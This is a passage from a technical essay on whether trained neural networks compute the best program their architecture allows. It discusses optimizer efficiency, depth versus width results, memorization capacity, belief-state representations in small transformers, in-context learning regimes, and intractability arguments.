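An optimizer with a $\rho_D$ of 2 gets as much from each token as AdamW gets from two, and a $\rho_N$ of 2 means the network performs as if it had twice as many parameters. For the four newer optimizers, $\rho_D$ ranged from 1.16 to 2.57, the highest being SOAP's, while $\rho_N$ stayed between 0.95 and 1.02. If SOAP's $\rho_D$ also held for the 7-billion-parameter example, the third term would fall from 0.17 to 0.12 and the second would hardly change.

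This suggests that better optimizers mainly reach the same limit sooner. We would also expect this result if $A/N^\alpha$ were the architecture gap, which no optimizer can reduce. But the evidence for that is weak. All five optimizers use gradients and start from random weights, so they could all miss the same better programs. The method also assumes that $E$ is the same for every optimizer. When each optimizer was fitted separately, $E$ was 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon. The entropy of text can't depend on the optimizer, so at least one of these values is wrong. Volkova and colleagues consider the separate fits unreliable because very different constants fit the runs almost equally well.

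### A deeper network that did worse

Comparing networks of different shapes can also reveal a shortfall. In January 2026, Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reported that a 64-layer transformer had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer one of about the same size. They attribute this to training. In their networks the gradient shrinks exponentially on its way back from the last layer to the first, so the early layers of a deep network learn slowly. These are some of their results:

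| Layers | Width | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,096 | 6.86 billion | 2.298 |
| 64 | 2,816 | 6.38 billion | 2.417 |
| 16 | 512 | 102 million | 3.435 |
| 24 | 512 | 127 million | 3.468 |
| 32 | 512 | 153 million | 3.441 |

The first two rows do not show that training is at fault, because a deeper network can copy a shallower one only if its layers are at least as wide, and here they are much narrower. The best program for 64 narrow layers may be worse than the best for 32 wide ones. The deeper network also has fewer parameters, although according to one passage in the paper it has more. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, that difference accounts for only about 0.005 nats of the gap. The rest could come from the narrower layers, from training, or from both.

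If the 16-layer and 24-layer networks of width 512 have attention heads of the same size, the 24-layer network can run the 16-layer network's program. Its best program therefore has a loss of at most 3.435 nats, the 16-layer network's loss, but its loss after training was 0.033 nats higher. It trained on fresh text throughout, so the gap isn't due to overfitting to a fixed sample.

Fahim and Karim used a single random seed and the same learning rate for every network, which makes it hard to tell whether depth caused the difference in loss. The 32-layer network did better than the 24-layer one, so some of the variation may be chance, and tuning the learning rate for each depth might remove the difference altogether. The conclusion about that 24-layer run still holds as long as the difference is larger than the error in measuring the losses.

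They also extrapolate to much larger models, and suggest that GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times deeper than it should be. But in all their comparisons above a billion parameters, the deeper networks are also narrower. A clearer test would be to train a 64-layer network of width 4,096 and see whether it matches the 32-layer one. Pascanu and colleagues warn that choosing a model only by what its architecture can express may be misleading. The networks of width 512 are an example, since the 24-layer one can express more but performed worse.

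### How many bits a network can store

Memorization is one task where we know an upper limit on how well the best program can do. Counting programs as before shows that a network with 16-bit weights can't reliably store more than 16 bits of arbitrary information per parameter.

Trained networks store much less. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers on made-up biographies and estimated how much information the networks could recall. With enough repetition, the networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, even after their weights were rounded to 8 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained networks on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. From how much better than chance the networks predicted these sequences, they estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight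 in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

For a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights, these rates would come to 14 billion and about 25 billion bits, out of a possible 112 billion. The rounded networks in the biography experiment used about a quarter of the 8 bits in each weight.

The limit may be unreachable, so these fractions don't show that training wastes the rest. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so those settings can't store different facts. Reordering hidden units accounts for very little of this redundancy. A layer of 1,000 units has about $2^{8530}$ equivalent orderings, which wastes about 8,530 of the millions of bits in the layer's weights. Rounding may matter more, because a small change to one weight often disappears when the network rounds the sum that contains it.

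Explicit constructions show what some machines can achieve. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs, each with its own 8-bit weight. The weight's 256 possible values can encode the answers to eight yes-or-no questions about the input. A small circuit of ReLU units can decode the answers by comparing the value with 128, subtracting 128 if the value is at least that large, then comparing the remainder with 64, and so on. If the circuit uses 2,000 weights, the network stores 8 million bits in 1,002,000 parameters, or 7.98 bits per parameter.

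That task is much easier than recalling a biography, because each input leads straight to the right weight. A person's name usually takes several tokens, which the network has to combine before it can locate the stored facts. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2021 that deep ReLU networks can memorize labels for almost arbitrary inputs using a number of parameters within logarithmic factors of the minimum. But logarithmic factors can easily be larger than the factor of four or five by which trained transformers fall short of the counting limit. The construction also uses very precise weights and isn't a transformer. These results leave open whether an ordinary transformer could store much more than 3.6 bits per parameter.

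*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* provides indirect evidence from 100 openly available models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, their factual accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If it had followed the trend in reasoning benchmarks, it would have risen by about 15 points a year.

The paper attributes this to a limit on how compactly networks can store facts. That is plausible, but the models may also all store less than their architectures allow, since they learn by gradient descent from broadly similar text. Many facts appear only a few times in that text, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks stored only about 1 bit per parameter when trained on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. If a transformer with weights set by hand stored 8 bits per parameter on Morris and colleagues' random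 sequences, that would show that training the same architecture had left more than half of its capacity unused.

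## What bounded optimality can explain about a trained network

When no one has achieved a lower loss with a network's architecture, one might explain what the network computes as the best that architecture allows. This explanation is informative if someone can derive the computation from the architecture, find it inside the trained network, and predict how it changes when the architecture or the data change, but not if it would fit any network. It also depends heavily on what counts as a constraint. Some researchers consider only the architecture, others add a penalty for complexity, and one can also include the optimizer.

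### Belief states under the limits of attention

Piotrowski and colleagues make the best case for explaining a trained network by its architecture alone. They trained one-layer transformers on token sequences from Mess3, a process with three possible tokens and three states that are hidden from the network. At each step the process stays in the same state with probability $1-2x$ and moves to each of the other two with probability $x$. Each state emits its own token with probability $a$ and each of the other two tokens with probability $(1-a)/2$.

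To predict the next token as well as possible, one has to keep track of a *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$ after each new token $z$:

$$b_{new} = \frac{b\,T^{(z)}}{b\,T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(z)}$ is the probability of moving from one state to another and emitting $z$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Every update needs the result of the update before it. A single attention layer can't work this way, because it reads all the earlier positions at once and adds up what it finds there. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore wrote down a *constrained* update that needs only addition:

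$$b_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left[ \Pr(S_t \mid z_s) - \pi \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, which assigns probability one third to each state, and $S_t$ is the current hidden state. Each token contributes the correction it would justify if it were the only token observed. In Mess3, a token $n$ places back contributes a correction $(1-3x)^n$ times as large as it would at the current position.

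Suppose $x = 0.15$ and $a = 0.6$. A single 0 raises the probability of its state from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. A 0 one place earlier adds 0.55 times as much. The table compares the two updates after a run of zeros.

| Zeros in a row | Exact belief | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| Very many | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The sum is too large because it counts information shared between tokens more than once. With $a = 0.8$, it would exceed 1 after two zeros and so could not be a probability.

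Piotrowski and colleagues looked at the network's vectors just after the attention step, for every sequence of up to ten tokens. Plotted along their main directions of variation, these vectors form a fractal pattern that differs from the pattern of exact beliefs. It closely matches the pattern of the constrained update for $a$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match gradually worsens outside that range. The attention shares fell with distance roughly as $(1-3x)^n$ and hardly depended on the tokens themselves. The token embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign to the one predicted, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why.

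The most convincing result concerns $x$ above 1/3, where $1-3x$ is negative and the corrections alternate in sign with distance. Attention shares cannot be negative, so one head can't produce that pattern, but two heads with opposite value vectors can. Single-head networks did worse on such data, and networks with two heads learned the predicted arrangement. The architecture can therefore be used to predict that the network will need another head once $x$ exceeds 1/3.

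However, the study doesn't prove that the constrained update is part of the best program. After the attention step, a feedforward network at each position brings the sum very close to the exact belief, so the constraint is visible in the intermediate vectors but hardly affects the final predictions. A flexible feedforward network might also recover the beliefs from a differently weighted sum. Piotrowski and colleagues assumed the form of the update, then confirmed it, but left open why gradient descent converges on it.

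Later studies have found belief states in other settings. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two hidden processes that influence each other, and a linear readout recovered the beliefs about both almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.992). *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight states in ordinary-looking text, and the language model's beliefs about it were a noisier version of the optimal observer's. These results show that the networks contain information about the beliefs, but they don't test whether the architecture determines how the networks compute them. An explanation based on architecture would also have to predict the noise in the language model's beliefs.

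### Networks that had room for a better program

A trained network sometimes fails to learn a better program that seems well within its capacity. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combine the outputs of five hidden processes. Joint beliefs about all five processes vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, whereas separate beliefs about each process need only 10 in total. If the processes are independent, separate beliefs lose no information, and the trained networks used about 10 dimensions even when they had 480 available.

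Shai and colleagues then made the processes depend on each other in a way that separate beliefs can't capture. The networks still learned separate beliefs first, although these gave worse predictions, and only later added dimensions. Lack of room in the vectors can't explain why the wider networks learned in that order.

An earlier case comes from linear regression. In the version that one layer of linear attention solves with a single gradient step, every sequence has new coefficients. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) instead draws the coefficients from a fixed pool. The Bayes-optimal predictor then weights each list of coefficients in the pool by how well it fits the examples, and predicts with the weighted average. Ridge regression doesn't use the pool, so it has a higher loss on the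 training distribution but works much better for coefficients from outside the pool.

Their main network had eight layers and received up to 16 examples in eight dimensions. With pools of up to about 64 lists, it behaved like the pool-based predictor and did badly on new coefficients. With larger pools it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ lists, training on more sequences brought the network closer to the pool-based predictor. Above the threshold, more sequences brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the pool-based predictor has a lower loss.

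Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training distribution can't fully explain this, but the architecture might. If the network has the usual GPT-2 proportions, its layers contain 4,096 feedforward units in total, and it may be unable to compare the examples with 32,768 lists of coefficients. Making a smaller network wider or deeper raised its threshold, which fits this explanation. But reducing *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, also raised the threshold without changing the architecture. Raventós and colleagues also modeled imperfect memory by blurring the coefficients in a pool-based predictor, and the network still did better than this predictor on new coefficients. Nobody has shown whether better weights exist for the same network with pools this large.

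### A trade-off between loss and complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear regression, on classifying noisy items, and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. In each case the training sequences came from a fixed pool of regression problems, labeled items or urns. They compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors, a *memorizing* predictor whose prior covers only the pool and a *generalizing* predictor whose prior is the distribution the pool was drawn from. With medium-sized pools, the networks first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one, so we know that better weights existed than the ones they had earlier in training.

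Since the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, the network was not yet running its best program in the first stage. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch by treating training as a learner that weighs evidence against a preference for simple programs. After $N$ training steps with a pool of size $D$, the log odds in favor of the memorizing predictor are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta)$$

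where $L_M$ and $L_G$ are the losses of the memorizing and generalizing predictors on the training distribution, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure their complexity. The network's prediction should then be a weighted average, in which the memorizing predictor has weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

The complexity of a predictor is in principle the length of the shortest program that computes it. That length can't be computed in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and data and used the size of the smallest resulting file. The memorizing predictor's file has to include the pool, so it grows with $D$. The exponent $\alpha$ accounts for networks learning less and less from each additional example, $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ scales the evidence.

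A made-up example shows how the switch happens. Let $\alpha = 0.5$, and suppose the complexity term is 4 and the loss term is 2 after 10,000 steps. Then $\eta = -2$ and the memorizing predictor has a weight of 12%. After 40,000 steps the loss term has doubled to 4 and the weights are equal. After 90,000 steps the memorizing predictor's weight is 88%. If a larger pool halved the difference in loss, that alone would delay equal weights until 160,000 steps, and the larger pool's greater complexity would delay them further.

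Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to some of the networks' predictions and also tested the formula on other pool sizes and training times. They did this for 72 combinations of task and network settings, with 11 training runs each. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions and agreed with 92% of the classification networks' answers. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. These are very good fits for a formula with three fitted constants, and leaving out any one of the constants made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, for example, the formula penalized complexity far too much.

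This optimum differs from the one Russell and Subramanian defined. It belongs to a learner that trades off loss against complexity, so the program it favors at a given moment may have a higher loss than another program the machine can run. Any behavior is optimal under some cost function, so the explanation is only as good as the independent evidence for the cost function used. The complexity measure provides some, because it comes from file sizes rather than from the networks. But its weight, $\beta$, does come from the networks, and it fell as the feedforward layers got wider. The measure failed in three of the classification settings, and Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to repair the fit. They acknowledge that a short computer program may not be simple for a transformer.

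The formula also omits an effect of the optimizer. It implies that the networks eventually match the memorizing predictor completely, but some networks trained with a constant learning rate leveled off before that. Lowering the rate during training helped, but not reliably. In one regression setting, this worked when the rate first rose for 500 steps but failed when it first rose for 5,000.

Researchers disagree about what happens with very large pools. Raventós and colleagues trained a small network for two million steps and found that, above its threshold, it kept getting closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their own networks also got closer to ridge regression, but got closer to the memorizing predictor even faster. Wurgaft's group expects such networks to switch to the memorizing predictor eventually. If so, the threshold partly reflects how long people train.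 Neither group trained long enough to find out.

### Counting the optimizer as part of the machine

If the learning rate affects which program a network ends up with, one could include the whole training procedure in the constraint. Pascanu and colleagues come close to this by describing the optimizer as changing what an architecture can effectively express. The network would then be optimal if it ran the best program that its architecture and training procedure could reach.

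To make that precise, let $P$ be a training procedure, including how it chooses the starting weights and how long it runs. Two runs almost never end at exactly the same weights, so we count programs as the same if their outputs differ by at most some tolerance. If $R_\delta(P)$ is the set of programs that $P$ finds with probability at least $\delta$, the best reachable program is

$$f_{reach} = \operatorname{argmin}_{f \,\in\, R_\delta(P)} L(f)$$

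Nobody expects gradient descent to train a network to compute the parity of 15 hidden bits out of 30, even if good weights exist. It seems odd to explain the network's behavior by an optimum that its training could never have found.

People usually infer which programs training can reach from where training ended. If the only evidence is a single run, the program it found is the only one known to be reachable, so it is also the best of them, and every trained network would be optimal by definition. More runs don't necessarily help. At some student sizes, all of Şimşek and colleagues' runs ended at the same inferior program, which would count as optimal if the reachable set were inferred from those runs.

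A defender can reply that researchers have to describe the set before the run it is supposed to explain. This is possible in solved cases such as the Markov chain, where the basins follow from the starting weights and the data. In larger networks, a researcher could estimate the set from one group of runs and use it to predict another. Hardness theorems can also rule out some programs beforehand, though they don't show which of the others training will reach.

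Even then, the answer depends on how one describes the procedure. If the procedure starts the simplified network on the alternating chain with weights close to zero, the only reachable program is the one that ignores its input, so it is also the best reachable one. If the procedure instead draws $e$ and $w$ at random between $-2$ and 2, many runs reach the correct program, so the run that started close to zero no longer ends at the best reachable program, even though the network is the same. Anyone making such a claim therefore has to specify the distribution of starting weights as carefully as the architecture.

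It also isn't clear how much calling a program "best" adds to the explanation. If we know that every run from a certain region ends at the same program, the basins already explain the outcome. Optimality explains something further only when several programs are reachable and training reliably reaches the best of them. Whether it does can be tested, and sometimes it doesn't. At other student sizes, Şimşek and colleagues' runs were split between a better program and a worse one.

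For these reasons, it seems better to exclude the optimizer from the machine and report the training gap separately. Including the optimizer makes sense for someone choosing between training procedures, because they are evaluating the procedure itself.

### How the optimum was found

Cognitive scientists have debated a similar problem. In their account of resource-rational analysis, Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution has already found good decision methods for most situations. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that this only moves the difficulty to evolution, because a method that is easy to use may still be extremely hard to find.

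Rich and colleagues formalize the search as the problem of finding a mind whose average score is at least some minimum and whose cost is at most some maximum. The input is a set of situations, a set of possible actions, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of possible minds, each with a cost. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for minds that economize on resources, by showing that a fast method for solving it would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Random variation and selection don't avoid the difficulty, because a randomized search is still a computation and is subject to the same limits.

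By contrast, a mind that checks every possible action and takes the best is easy to find, since a short general program is enough. But that mind would take far too long to make a decision. Either the search for the mind or the mind's own decision is intractable, and calling the mind optimal does not explain either one.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019), by the same group, extends the argument to learning. It considers people who rely on a collection of simple rules of thumb, and proves that finding even an adequate collection is intractable by any process. The group concludes that the theory that people use such rules is incomplete until someone explains how people could have acquired them. They don't conclude that people have no such rules.

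Van Rooij, Kwisthout and their coauthors examined five interpretations of the claim that the system merely behaves *as if* it were optimal, and concluded that none of them avoids the problem.

The objection carries over to neural networks, where Blum and Rivest proved that finding good weights is NP-complete even for three units. Explaining a network as the best program therefore requires an account of how training found that program. But the theorems concern the worst case, and such an account may be available for a particular network. For one layer of linear attention, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to the best program from suitable starting weights, so the explanation is complete under their assumptions. No such account is available for Mess3. Even without a proof, researchers can train a network repeatedly and compare the results with a known bound, which nobody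 can do with human evolution. This can establish that training reached the bound, but not why it did.

### Whether nearly optimal is enough

The most natural reply to Rich and colleagues is that the optimum would still explain roughly what the system does even if evolution or gradient descent only got close to it.

One weakness of the reply is that getting close to the optimum can be as hard as reaching it. The theorem about minds covers any minimum score above zero, so it applies even to minds that are only good enough. Van Rooij, Wright and a coauthor argue more generally that describing a mental ability as a rough approximation to something intractable doesn't help explain it. They recommend revising the description of what the system computes until it is something the system could compute.

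The other weakness is that a small gap between a network's loss and the optimum doesn't determine which algorithm the network uses. In Mess3 with $x = 0.15$ and $a = 0.6$, after a long run of zeros, the exact belief gives another 0 a probability of 0.440, while the sum of corrections gives it 0.464. Predicting from the sum would raise the loss at that point by only about 0.001 nats, compared with 0.025 for ignoring the earlier tokens. A researcher who knew only that a network was within 0.01 nats of the optimum there couldn't tell whether it computed exact beliefs or stopped at the sum. Piotrowski and colleagues could tell because they had worked out both patterns beforehand and looked for them in the network's vectors.

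The two programs in that example at least make similar predictions, but the two in the regression experiments can behave very differently outside the training distribution. As the pool grows, the pool-based predictor's loss on its own pool approaches that of ridge regression, so a network running either one is close to optimal there. Yet near the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues, the pool-based predictor still does much worse than ridge regression on new coefficients. Knowing that a network trained on such a pool is nearly optimal therefore wouldn't tell a user whether it can solve a problem it has never seen.
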